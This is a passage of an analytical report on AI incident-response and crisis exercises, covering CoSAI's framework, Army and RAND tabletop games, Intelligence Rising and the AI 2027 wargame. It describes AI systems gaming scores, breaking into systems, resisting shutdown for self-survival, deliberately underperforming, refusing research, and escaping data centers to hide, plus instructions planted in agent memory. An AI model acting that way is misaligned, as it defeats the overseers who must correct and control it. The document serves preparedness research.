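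This criticism applies particularly to tabletop exercises, because participants risk nothing by sharing a fictional secret. They can all agree to share information even if their legal departments would forbid it in a real incident. A more useful inject would give participants a reason not to share. For example, Calder's supplier might learn that another insurer's agent is also splitting claims, but have a contract that bars it from telling anyone. The supplier's lawyer would have to attend and say what the company would actually release.

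CISA's playbook partly addresses Lucas's concern, because a company that knows what CISA may do with a report has one less reason to fear sending it. But the playbook is a single guide for a very mixed group, and Lucas found it hard to define one sharing protocol that would work for everybody.

Lucas also doubted that AI incidents differ much from other cyber incidents. His initial impression was that AI is a technique spreading through existing fields, such as finance and health care, whose procedures are robust enough to adapt, even to a faster pace. CISA's alert of November 30, 2026 supports this view for incidents in which attackers use AI. According to the summary in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), tools such as PentAGI and HexStrike let attackers reach more organizations faster, but don't change their methods or the vulnerabilities they target.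 A company that already rehearses ordinary break-ins could run the same scenario with less time between injects.

The October practices reach the opposite conclusion about agents that act without instructions. In that document, NIST, NSA and CISA identify "novel considerations", which they attribute mainly to the agents' ability to act and their skill at hacking. Calder's score-gaming agent is an example, since there was no intruder to shut out.

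### How AI changes the response steps

Cybersecurity teams usually detect an incident, analyze it, contain it, remove the cause and recover. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, has worked out what AI changes at each step. OASIS Open announced the result in November 2025 in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025). In *Defending AI Systems* (2025), CoSAI argued that traditional playbooks were not designed for the challenges of increasingly autonomous agents. Still, its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) builds on NIST's general guidance for responding to incidents, so Lucas was right that much of the existing process carries over.

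An ordinary security team may not keep the records needed to detect an AI incident. CoSAI wants organizations to log each prompt and answer, the documents the AI retrieved, the tools it called and the version of the model. Staff also need to know what normal use looks like, or they will get more false alarms than they can handle. At Calder, the clearest early sign was an unusually short queue of referrals, which would not alarm a security analyst watching for strange logins.

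Analysis is harder because a model can respond differently to the same input, so investigators can't count on replaying an event and need the original output. CoSAI allows investigators to use AI to summarize the evidence, but warns that attackers can target those tools too and suggests running them in an isolated environment. In a drill, a facilitator could give the team an AI-written summary that omits one important line from the logs and see whether anyone opens the logs.

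A team can contain an agent without shutting it down by disabling its tools, reducing its permissions, resetting its memory or quarantining the documents it reads. Calder could stop the agent from approving claims and still let it sort incoming paperwork. But resetting a memory that contains a planted instruction also destroys the evidence of it. CoSAI therefore has responders make forensic copies, including of the model and the database it searches, before they contain the incident. If that takes half an hour, the count on Calder's wall rises by 18. Holding back the 4 pm payments first would give the team time to make the copies.

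Removing the cause may mean deleting poisoned data and rebuilding the search index made from it, changing the agent's instructions, or returning to an older model. CoSAI then has the team try to reproduce the attack. The exercise shouldn't end after one failed attempt, which proves less than it would with ordinary software because the model might respond differently next time. For recovery, CoSAI recommends restoring functions in phases, with closer monitoring and leadership approval at important stages. It also recommends that any retrained model pass tests for robustness and bias first.

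CoSAI also provides a sample chart of who does what. An AI engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander answers for the decision, lawyers advise and the communications staff are told. Nobody from the business unit appears in the chart, although the unit loses the service. At Calder, the head of claims knows about customers stuck in hotels that the incident commander may not know about. CoSAI tells organizations to adapt the chart, and adding the business unit would be a good first change.

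The framework covers attacks much better than misalignment. It defines one incident type, "Rogue Agentic AI", as an agent taking unexpected actions, and gives the example of an agent that closes a curtain when a user says "thanks" in a chat. A hidden instruction could produce the same behavior, so even this example doesn't clearly separate misalignment from compromise. All six of CoSAI's sample playbooks deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data, instructions planted in an agent's memory and stolen cloud credentials.

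Staff following one of those playbooks could miss a misaligned agent. The playbook starts with a scan for hostile instructions in what users type, what the AI retrieves and how the agent is configured. If the scan finds one, staff may suspend the user's session, filter the retrieved document or take the agent offline, then alert the security team. If the scan finds nothing, the procedure ends. Calder's score-gaming agent would pass this scan because nobody planted hostile instructions. That's reasonable for a playbook about a single kind of attack, as long as staff then turn to another playbook. A facilitator can test this by announcing that the scan is clean and asking what the team does next.

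CoSAI recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, with a different type of scenario each time. It lists 20 types of incident, so covering one per exercise would take five years. Most organizations would do better to choose the few that could stop their business, and to include at least one with no attacker. CoSAI also recommends timed, hands-on drills in which staff read logs, contain a fault and restore a system. Those drills would show whether the logs from the first step exist.

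### When the AI belongs to the attacker

The US Army's best-known AI exercises are about defending against an enemy that uses AI, rather than an AI system going wrong. The first, in September 2025, brought together about 15 chief executives and led to projects on budgeting, supply chains and getting AI tools to soldiers. It had little to do with incident response. The second, on April 27, 2026, focused on cyber defense. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day event at the Pentagon with 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike.

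Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes an exercise set in 2027, during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. In the scenario, an adversary was using AI to launch repeated cyberattacks on Army networks, and the attacks adapted to the defenses faster than people could respond. The event was closer to a seminar than a wargame. Each executive suggested how to handle the crisis, then took questions from officers and officials, but the simulated attacks did not adapt to anyone's proposals.

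AI also came up as a defense. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber advisor to the Army secretary, said the Army already uses AI well to detect intrusions and now wants agents that can act to stop them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, came away wanting a "risk continuum", a policy that would let agents act with less human involvement as the threat grows.

That policy needs a scenario in which a defending agent makes a mistake, but the published accounts of the exercise don't describe one. The agent might mistake a burst of legitimate supply orders for an attack and cut off a base's logistics network during the crisis. Without such a scenario, participants see the harm caused by slow human approval but not the mistakes that approval prevents. Eubank acknowledged the gap in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, saying that the Army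 was at a "very nascent stage" of learning to defend the AI it uses.

The choice of participants may also have affected the advice. The Army asked companies that sell AI and security products which existing AI tools it should adopt, and it planned to test some of those tools in two units soon afterward. The companies were unlikely to recommend waiting. Still, none of the 19 things Eubank wrote down to consider or improve was a product, which suggests that the discussion covered much more than what the companies had to sell.

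In one part of the discussion, participants considered how to make an enemy's AI agents go wrong by luring and manipulating them. The same methods might also deceive the Army's own agents, so planners could use these methods as the plot of an exercise about an AI compromise. ANSSI's airport scenario had already used a plot of this kind.

Later US exercises kept AI on the attacker's side. In July 2026, members of Congress took part in a tabletop exercise about a crisis over Taiwan and weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on another 2026 tabletop exercise about attacks by AI agents, which revealed problems for ports and transportation authorities. CSIS wants the government to hold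 more detailed games that vary the warning time, the order of the attacks and how far private companies cooperate. It would be natural to also vary whether the defenders' own agents still work.

The Army could rehearse AI incidents during staged combat, a more realistic setting than a Pentagon seminar. In 2026 soldiers at Fort Irwin spent days in such combat using a new AI-powered command platform that combines more than 40 applications. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) says the platform will probably become one of the military's most attractive hacking targets. Organizers could feed such a platform a false position for a friendly unit and time how long a soldier takes to notice.

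## Crisis exercises for government leaders

In crisis exercises, ministers and senior officials rehearse the decisions they may have to make if an AI incident spreads beyond one company. They may have to decide whether to cut off a data center that hospitals depend on, or whether to phone a rival government, knowing only what their advisers tell them.

Most of the published results come from RAND, a US research organization that studies public policy. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the thinking behind RAND's exercises. The exercises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some researchers define as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Smith and colleagues expect the US government to make its AGI policy mostly in response to crises. But the government can still find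 out before a crisis what it would wish it had during one.

### Two hours and two turns

RAND calls the format "Day After", after one of its older methods. An exercise takes two hours and involves 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. In the American version, they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who agree on advice for the president. Each player represents one post and its department's interests, but doesn't have to imitate the person who holds the post. The facilitator plays the national security advisor, who convenes the meeting, and can therefore press for a recommendation while staying in role.

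In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis that has just begun, using fictional intelligence reports and public information, and answers their questions. The players also receive courses of action drawn up by their imaginary staffs. The facilitator then leads them in discussing their goals, their options and the possible consequences, so that they can make a recommendation to the president.

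The second turn moves the scenario forward, usually to a worse situation. After another briefing and discussion, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first recommendations given what they now know. Some runs end with a step RAND calls backcasting, in which the players work backward from the crisis to identify what somebody could have done earlier to prevent or soften it.

RAND sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume the rest of the world is much as it is today, so they can't solve the crisis with an agency or treaty that doesn't exist yet.

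Notetakers record what the players ask for and what their arguments imply they lack. Analysts who watched then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario, mainly to identify needs rather than to produce a score. They look for judgments the players struggled to make, capabilities they wished the government had, and playbooks that someone should write.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so the second briefing is the same whatever the players recommended in the first turn. In the exercise set at Calder Mutual, the fictional insurer, players who stop the agent see the count on the wall stop too. Players on RAND's Principals Committee get no such feedback, so they can't find out whether their plan would have worked. But the format is cheap enough to repeat with many different groups, which RAND wanted because nobody knows whose experience will matter in a crisis over AGI.

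### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The table shows who took part. "Principals" are the most senior officials.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
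| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those played in the last run. The players in the third run were nearly all analysts, most of them junior. RAND invited officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, and the former officials included deputy secretaries. RAND mixed people who knew AI well with policymakers who were merely interested in it, because a real crisis meeting would probably include both.

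If the analysts in the third run and the officials in the fourth raise the same problem, it probably doesn't come from the habits of one profession. The runs weren't identical, though, because RAND made small changes to the story and the courses of action along the way.

The scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. In Los Angeles 26 people are dead. Disruptions have spread across the United States, and a fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to decide how to respond, whom to suspect and how to prevent another attack.

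A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to act on their own, for example by taking over factories. They have no known motives and do not communicate. In Stix and colleagues' terms, this is at least a "bounded" loss of control, far more serious than Calder's deviation.

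### Three suspects and one phone call to Beijing

In every run, the players argued about who was behind the first attack and whether China was involved. They needed to know because each possibility required a different response, and the responses interfered with one another.

The players considered an attack by China an act of war. They would want an assertive response, with forces in place before China could move in another important area, such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched the attack, the players would want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they would need China's help quickly, because both countries would have to lock down their networks before the agent spread further.

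A committee can't hedge by combining military mobilization with cooperation. A rapid mobilization near Taiwan would wreck any attempt to work closely with Beijing, and offering to cooperate would make little sense after an act of war. If the United States mistook a runaway agent for a Chinese attack, it could start a conflict with the country whose help it most needed while the agent kept spreading. If it made the opposite mistake, it might explain its defenses to the attacker.

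The players in all four runs worried about further attacks, and they said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them toward more aggressive and disruptive measures. This gave them a reason to act quickly despite the other uncertainty that favored waiting.

When the attacker is an AI agent, asking who did it also involves several questions. The players wanted to know where the agents came from or who owned them, and separately whether the attack was accidental or intentional. If an agent came from a Chinese laboratory that had lost control of it, "China" and "a rogue AI" would both be partly right, and the sensible response would probably still be to call Beijing. Tracing an agent to its developer therefore doesn't show that the developer ordered the attack. In the break-in at Hugging Face, a small real case, the agents were OpenAI's but were not acting on its instructions.

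Because attribution might take too long, the players looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was to blame. They proposed strengthening cyberdefenses around critical infrastructure and military assets, including command and communications. They also wanted to isolate data centers that might be compromised and plan how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles. Holding back the 4 pm payments at Calder was also a no-regret decision.

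The name slightly overstates the benefit of these measures. Leaders won't regret them if they turn out to be wrong about the culprit, but isolating a data center can still take down a bank or a hospital that had nothing to do with the attack, and another government would have to isolate a data center abroad. Still, the measures give a committee something useful to recommend on the first day that it probably won't have to reverse two days later.

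### Turning off some machines and leaving others on

The players in all four runs also wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have reached, but they doubted that the US government could do it. A general shutdown might be impossible, and if it worked, it would stop water pumps and ambulances along with the dangerous robots. The players wanted a way to switch off only the riskiest systems.

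Such a shutdown would take a good deal of preparation. The government would have to know which systems are in use and which are vulnerable. When the players tried to decide what infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, because they had nothing more precise. Officials could use that list to focus on water or energy, but not to decide which pumping station to disconnect first.

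The government would also need the companies that build and run the machines to cooperate at short notice. Many of the robots might be imports, so some of those companies would be abroad. The government would also need a way to stop the machines. Some players suggested building physical switches into them, presumably because a machine under an attacker's control might not respond to a command sent over the network.

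In two of the runs, backcasting led the players to raise concerns about security, civil rights, and whether so many manufacturers could feasibly fit such switches. Anyone who stole the means to stop every delivery robot or car in a city would have a weapon, and a government could misuse it too. Players also couldn't say how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society, and asked for estimates.

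In RAND's summary of the first turn, the government is already considering whether to shut down digital systems, so it isn't surprising that everybody discussed the idea. Their low regard for the government's ability to do it is only an opinion, but it is more informative, especially in the fourth run, where every player had worked in government.

### A week later

Once the players knew they faced uncontrolled agents, every group wanted to attack them, but none was sure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area and would cause some of the same damage as the agents. The players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. In each run, at least some players expected that defending against AI attacks would require AI, and wanted a plan for developing it during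 a cyberattack. That would be difficult, because nobody could be sure which computers to trust.

Each group also concluded that the United States would need help from other countries, including China, and wished that a back channel to Beijing about runaway AI already existed. RAND had nobody play China, so the players never faced a Chinese government that might refuse, demand something in return or suspect a trick. Their conclusion that a channel would help seems sound, but they had no way to learn how much.

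In two runs, the players disagreed about whether to ask the public for help. Some thought the threat was grave enough to enlist civilians, possibly even to destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed to get through the crisis. Neither run's players settled the question, but both groups agreed that the government would need to have its messages ready.

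Players in only one of the four runs raised the most practical objection, that agents like these would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. All the groups had recommended measures that depended on coordination with companies and foreign governments, so they would need a means of communication that the agents couldn't reach. A single run could easily have missed this problem, which is a good argument for running a scenario more than once.

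### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

In July 2026 RAND published the results of three European exercises. It developed them with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The exercises used the Day After format with slightly larger groups. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

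The crisis concerns FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a company that the government has publicly supported and funded. Criminals are using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable competitor with few safety limits appears. The new model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The government could press FlowGPT's developer to block accounts or tighten its filters, but it has no similar way to recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

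This scenario is about misuse. FlowGPT does what its users ask, no intruder has altered it, and it isn't pursuing its own aims. The exercise therefore doesn't give officials practice with a model that stops following instructions, but two of the findings also apply to that case.

One problem was that the officials had no agreed threshold at which a run of AI incidents becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. This problem didn't appear in the Robot Insurgency reports, probably because 26 deaths in one city are clearly a crisis. Criminal misuse builds up gradually, and so would an incident in which an agent quietly took on more access than anyone had given it. A government could agree beforehand to convene the cabinet if, say, a certain number of hospitals lose their systems in one week. Any such number will be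 somewhat arbitrary, but convening by mistake does little harm.

The other finding is that the government had no trustworthy test of its own for how dangerous the model was, so it relied on risk assessments that the developer provided voluntarily and that might be biased. The developer also chose what other information to share. Because the government had backed the company, acting against it would mean admitting a failure of oversight and damaging an asset the government had paid for. But public money also gives a government leverage, and RAND suggests using funding and purchasing to obtain more information from developers.

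Even an honest developer may be wrong about what its misaligned model has done. In July 2026, OpenAI did not at first recognize that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. If a cabinet had phoned the company in the early days, OpenAI might have sincerely given it a wrong answer.

The conclusion that governments need independent testing suits one of the organizers, the UK AI Security Institute, whose job is to test models. It may still be right, but it would be more convincing if other organizers' exercises led to it too.

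The officials also had no baseline survey of how exposed their infrastructure and government systems were, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They found that specific, practical advice to the most exposed organizations was more useful than a broad public warning or silence. They discussed whether to share intelligence with only a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. International negotiations during the crisis were too slow to help.

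### The rest of the RAND series

RAND has used the format for several other problems. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have already reached it and asks for government support. Players had to judge whether these technical claims were true. Those most afraid of falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those most afraid of the technology were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Players most wanted better biological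 surveillance and early warning. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five tabletop exercises to study what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks. In autumn 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, and said the aim was preparedness rather than prediction. The total is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page.

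### Other ways to put officials through a crisis

On March 26, 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a research institute, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day event in Ottawa for about 30 people. Participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They received a background paper in advance and did not have to respond to a simulated emergency.

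In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain how they constructed the futures that the participants discussed. They combined five possible speeds of AI progress up to 2030 with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, then chose five of the 30 resulting combinations. In one, progress stalls and misuse is the main worry. In another, AI is advanced and mostly controllable, but society depends on it so heavily that people gradually lose their part in decisions. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which is controlled by several rival powers in one scenario, by a single power in another, and by nobody in the last.

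The participants could compare these futures but didn't have to make decisions under time pressure, so the day was closer to strategic planning than to a crisis exercise. Planning suits the fifth future, which, like a strict loss of control, leaves no response to rehearse once it has arrived. The recommendation there is to prevent anyone from building such a system. Other recommendations include deciding where to limit AI's role, for instance in launching nuclear missiles, and preparing for cooperation between rival powers.

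The report's main conclusion is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had chosen mostly extreme scenarios because these are more challenging and more neglected, so a day spent on them was likely to lead to this conclusion. Their argument for it doesn't depend on the workshop, however. They reason that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would be too serious for governments to ignore.

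The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation of April 2025, which involved ambiguous intelligence about an AI laboratory, had a design closer to RAND's. Some players took the roles of the CIA and the State Department, while others played China. The American players therefore had to deal with people who had their own priorities, which RAND's players did not have to do in the Robot Insurgency. The session began with a presentation of the institute's research on AI risks, which may have influenced what participants noticed afterward. The participant who complained that there was no plan or manual added that it seemed impossible to write one covering every possible threat. RAND's players wanted a detailed plan. The no-regret list may be the best compromise, since it can be written without predicting the threat.

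In August 2026, the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council held an exercise in Dalian, China, beside a meeting of senior officials from APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies. About 40 people from a dozen economies took part. Luo and Miailhe (2026) describe how two taskforces worked through three rounds of a disruption to regional shipping and trade. The disruption turned out to have no malicious actor behind it. Every AI system involved was seeking efficiency, as its operator intended, and the harm came from how the systems interacted. Of the published exercises for officials, this one comes closest to simulating a plain AI failure.

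In every round, the organizers also had each participant privately record how worried they were, how serious the economic damage looked and how well they understood the cause. Private answers are better evidence than an open discussion, where a confident minister can make the others sound confident too. Worry and estimated damage rose sharply from the second round onward, but understanding stayed low until late in the exercise. Luo and Miailhe conclude that an emergency plan that starts only after somebody confirms the cause will start too late.

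The participants were slow to identify what they saw because they had no agreed way to recognize and classify AI incidents. Cooperation between governments was improvised and late because they had not agreed on a channel beforehand. Both taskforces independently asked for one running from technical staff up to trade officials.

### What the scripts held back

Some of these findings were almost certain from the design of the exercise, because the players asked for information that the organizers had left out. RAND withheld the culprit in the first turn of the Robot Insurgency, and the players asked for better attribution. In the second turn, the agents were silent and had no known motives, and the players said they needed a better understanding of a rogue agent's motivations and psychology. The table separates what the scripts supplied from what the participants contributed.

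| Finding | Where it came up | What the script made likely | What the participants added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders must act before they know the cause | Robot Insurgency, Dalian, the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation | The writers hid the cause or made it ambiguous | In the Robot Insurgency, that the right responses to different culprits exclude one another |
| Governments lack a ready channel to each other | Robot Insurgency, the European exercises, Dalian | The trouble crossed borders | That none of the channels they knew of would work fast enough |
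| Governments depend on companies for facts and skills | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, the European exercises | No independent test of the AI was available | That most AI talent works in private companies |
| Nobody has agreed when an AI incident is a crisis, or what kind it is | The European exercises, Dalian | The harm had no single dramatic beginning, or no obvious author | That the debate used up time they needed for the response |
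| Governments need to understand a rogue AI's motives | Robot Insurgency | The agents did not communicate | Little beyond the request |

The finding that governments lack a channel to each other is probably the most reliable of these. Americans discussing runaway agents, Europeans discussing criminals and an Asia-Pacific group discussing shipping all noticed the gap, which exists outside the scenarios. The next most reliable is the finding that governments depend on companies. RAND designed all three exercises in which it appeared, but they dealt with very different crises, and AI specialists do tend to work at companies.

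The demand for faster attribution is harder to judge. The players' reasoning about China, terrorists and a rogue agent holds up independently of the exercise. But they learned who was responsible only in the second turn, a week later in the story, so they couldn't find out whether knowing on the first day would have changed what they did. They may have overrated early attribution because people often overvalue information they can't yet have.

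Smith and colleagues at RAND suggest that future runs might let players analyze and attribute the attack rapidly, or give them finished playbooks to criticize. Comparing those runs with the first four would show whether either change makes a difference, though only roughly because there are so few runs. If players who know on the first day that no government sent the agents still spend the hour arguing about Taiwan, money for faster attribution might be better spent elsewhere.

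## Wargames with competing teams and a player acting as the AI

In an open-ended wargame, several teams play and each turn depends on the moves they made in the last, whereas everyone in a RAND exercise sits on the same committee and follows a fixed script. In the wargame, one team plays the American government, another the Chinese government, and others the companies building AI. If the American team proposes a pause in AI development, the Chinese team can agree and then carry on in secret. The umpire decides whether American spies notice, and the next turn starts from that result.

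Players in these wargames find out how people with other interests might respond to their plan, but far more depends on the umpire. The umpire has to make up many of the assumptions during play, moments after hearing a move that nobody expected, so critics can't review them beforehand as they can in a scripted exercise.

### A turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it, according to its project page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) described the game after two years of development and more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each.

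The early games had hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator acted as umpire and decided the results, sometimes with the help of a random number. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, China preparing to build a small city on Mars, and an AGI that insiders were 25 to 75 percent confident was safe. The facilitator based all of these outcomes, including the exact unemployment rate, on their own judgment of what the players' actions would cause.

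The designers then wrote a more structured version for eight players. The United States and China each have a president and a defense chief, and Alphabet and Tencent each have a chief executive and a head of the AI lab.

Each turn begins with the facilitator's news about the state of the world. Players negotiate with one another, and each organization then chooses some public and some private actions. Each organization's main resource is "talent", a limited supply of AI specialists whom it assigns to research or to products. Research follows a chart on which earlier technologies unlock later ones. Players roll one die for each unit of talent they put into a project to determine whether it succeeds. If one six were enough for success, one unit of talent would give a 17 percent chance and four units a 52 percent chance, so poaching a rival's specialists could be worth a diplomatic dispute.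 The game also tracks "world chaos", a measure of global instability that rises with the side effects of AI. The facilitator works out the effects of everyone's actions and reports them at the start of the next turn.

Secret actions can shape a whole game. In one game, an experienced player running China put large resources into them from the start. China rolled badly for two rounds, but the investment kept bringing benefits and eventually gave it a powerful advantage in cyber operations. Meanwhile, the American team was leading an effort to cooperate on safety research.

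In the debrief, the facilitator reveals everything that was hidden, and players record which rulings they disagree with. Avin and colleagues consider this step crucial because it exposes the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

### Races, and what the rules contribute to them

The designers later reviewed 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), they found that technology companies generally ended up racing, and that companies emphasized safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. In the earlier games that Avin and colleagues describe, players almost always kept pursuing more advanced technology, even after previous advances had proved destabilizing. A good outcome for everyone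 often required them to cooperate on safety.

Some of the racing comes from the rules. Each turn an organization has talent to allocate among a chart of technologies, so research is the obvious move. The companies' double talk about safety is more informative, since no rule seems to require it. But Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had little idea what a technology executive cares about or can do, so some may have been imitating executives they knew from the news. The designers who reported these patterns also ruled on the moves, and another umpire might have rewarded caution more often.

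### A turn of the AI 2027 exercise

In the version of Intelligence Rising that Avin and colleagues describe, AI is a technology and nobody plays it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI, runs an exercise in which a player acts as the AI. The exercise is based on AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they produce superintelligence. The nonprofit has run the exercise more than 30 times, with players who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. A game takes four hours and works with 8 to 14 people.

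The scenario starts in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. China has stolen the AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and can run its own copy.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes an afternoon spent playing the AI. About a dozen people sat around a table, including a US president, the president's chief of staff and one man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. The other players chose actions to advance their characters' goals, while the AI grew more capable at the pace of the forecast, including at training its own successors.

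According to the AI Futures Project, most games end with the development of superintelligence, and every game includes cyberattacks. The governments sometimes leave power to the leading company. Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games escalate to a world war. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others.

Players begin with a theft of AI weights and with research already accelerating, which makes the most consistent of these outcomes likely. The nonprofit also drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises when it wrote AI 2027, so players now start from a story that previous players helped shape. Thirty games that end in superintelligence are therefore much weaker evidence than thirty independent forecasts. The outcomes that vary, such as whether a government intervenes, probably depend more on the players.

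### The shutdown that came too late

One participant has described a game in Washington, played with well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials, in which the AI openly went rogue, giving the players the clearest warning they could have hoped for. They shut the AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers, but they still lost. Locking everything down took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere.

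To their credit, the players recognized the danger and agreed on a response, but they also switched off all the other AI systems that might have competed with the rogue one, a decision they came to regret. Those decisions are evidence of how informed people might behave. The delay is harder to interpret. If the rounds worked as they did in Adler's game, any measure that took one round would have taken a few months of story time, however fast the players talked.

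The rest depended on the game allowing the AI to copy itself out of the data centers, run on a few computers that nobody found, and remain clever enough there to be dangerous. Today's strongest models need a lot of specialized hardware, so a copy on a few ordinary machines would be very slow unless software became much more efficient. Someone who expects AI to redesign itself may find that gain in efficiency easy to accept.

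The players also did not play out the defeat. "We lost" was their forecast, based on broad agreement at the end that the AI would probably outmaneuver everyone else. People who choose to spend an afternoon playing AI 2027 may be more likely than most to predict this.

Other games show that a shutdown can succeed in the exercise. One player took part in two variants. In the first, an unusually worried and competent US government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government had those qualities, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence than the United States, and it had nothing to offer when the Americans refused to stop. One of the exercise's designers thought China could have played more aggressively. A pause is probably easier to enforce before an AI has escaped than afterward, but three games with different players and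 premises can't establish that.

### A person in the AI's seat

Human judgment shapes the AI's behavior throughout these games. Designers list the possible aims, dice select one, a player imagines what an AI with that aim would do, and the umpire decides whether it works. If Adler's character resists being switched off, the player has correctly followed the aim the dice selected, but this isn't evidence that real AI systems would resist too.

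The AI's abilities are as hard to portray realistically as its motives. Adler concedes that any plan a human devises is probably worse than a superintelligence's. An umpire can compensate by letting mediocre plans succeed, but the AI's power then depends on how generous the umpire is. In the variant with the cautious Chinese government, the AIs gained influence early by persuading the humans they advised. The player who reported this wasn't sure that real systems would be as persuasive as those in the games. A human player also has a reason to seize power before the game ends that day, while a real AI with the same aims might wait for years.

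Still, the people who play AIs do more than repeat familiar stories. In one game, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build superintelligent successors because they didn't think they could control them. In another, the American AI stopped helping with research until people it trusted were in charge. In a third, the AI was on the humans' side but kept announcing that it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified the other players, who assumed it was misaligned. Its player explained after the game that they had been ensuring a smooth transition.

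Researchers could treat the refusals in the first two games as hypotheses and test them on real models. In the third story, the humans could see what the AI was doing but drew the wrong conclusion about its aims. They might make the same mistake with a real system.

### Dice, documents and more players

Rolling dice for the AI's aims stops a facilitator from deciding on the day that it will be misaligned, and the AI Futures Project's range of aims includes good, bad and mixed ones. But someone still sets the odds, so the number of games with a misaligned AI reflects only that choice. If four faces of a six-sided die mean "misaligned", the AI will be misaligned in about 20 games out of 30. It is more useful to compare games in which the AI has the same aims. For example, designers could check whether players catch a misaligned AI more often when someone plays an independent tester.

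A written source for the AI's aims also leaves the player less to invent. In the game with the cautious Chinese government, one of the AIs' goals was to follow their developer's published rules, so the players used OpenAI's as a reference. This raised the practical question of who physically controlled the computers and wrote the AI's standing instructions during a power struggle at an American lab, which the game would have missed if the AI had been played as a simple villain.

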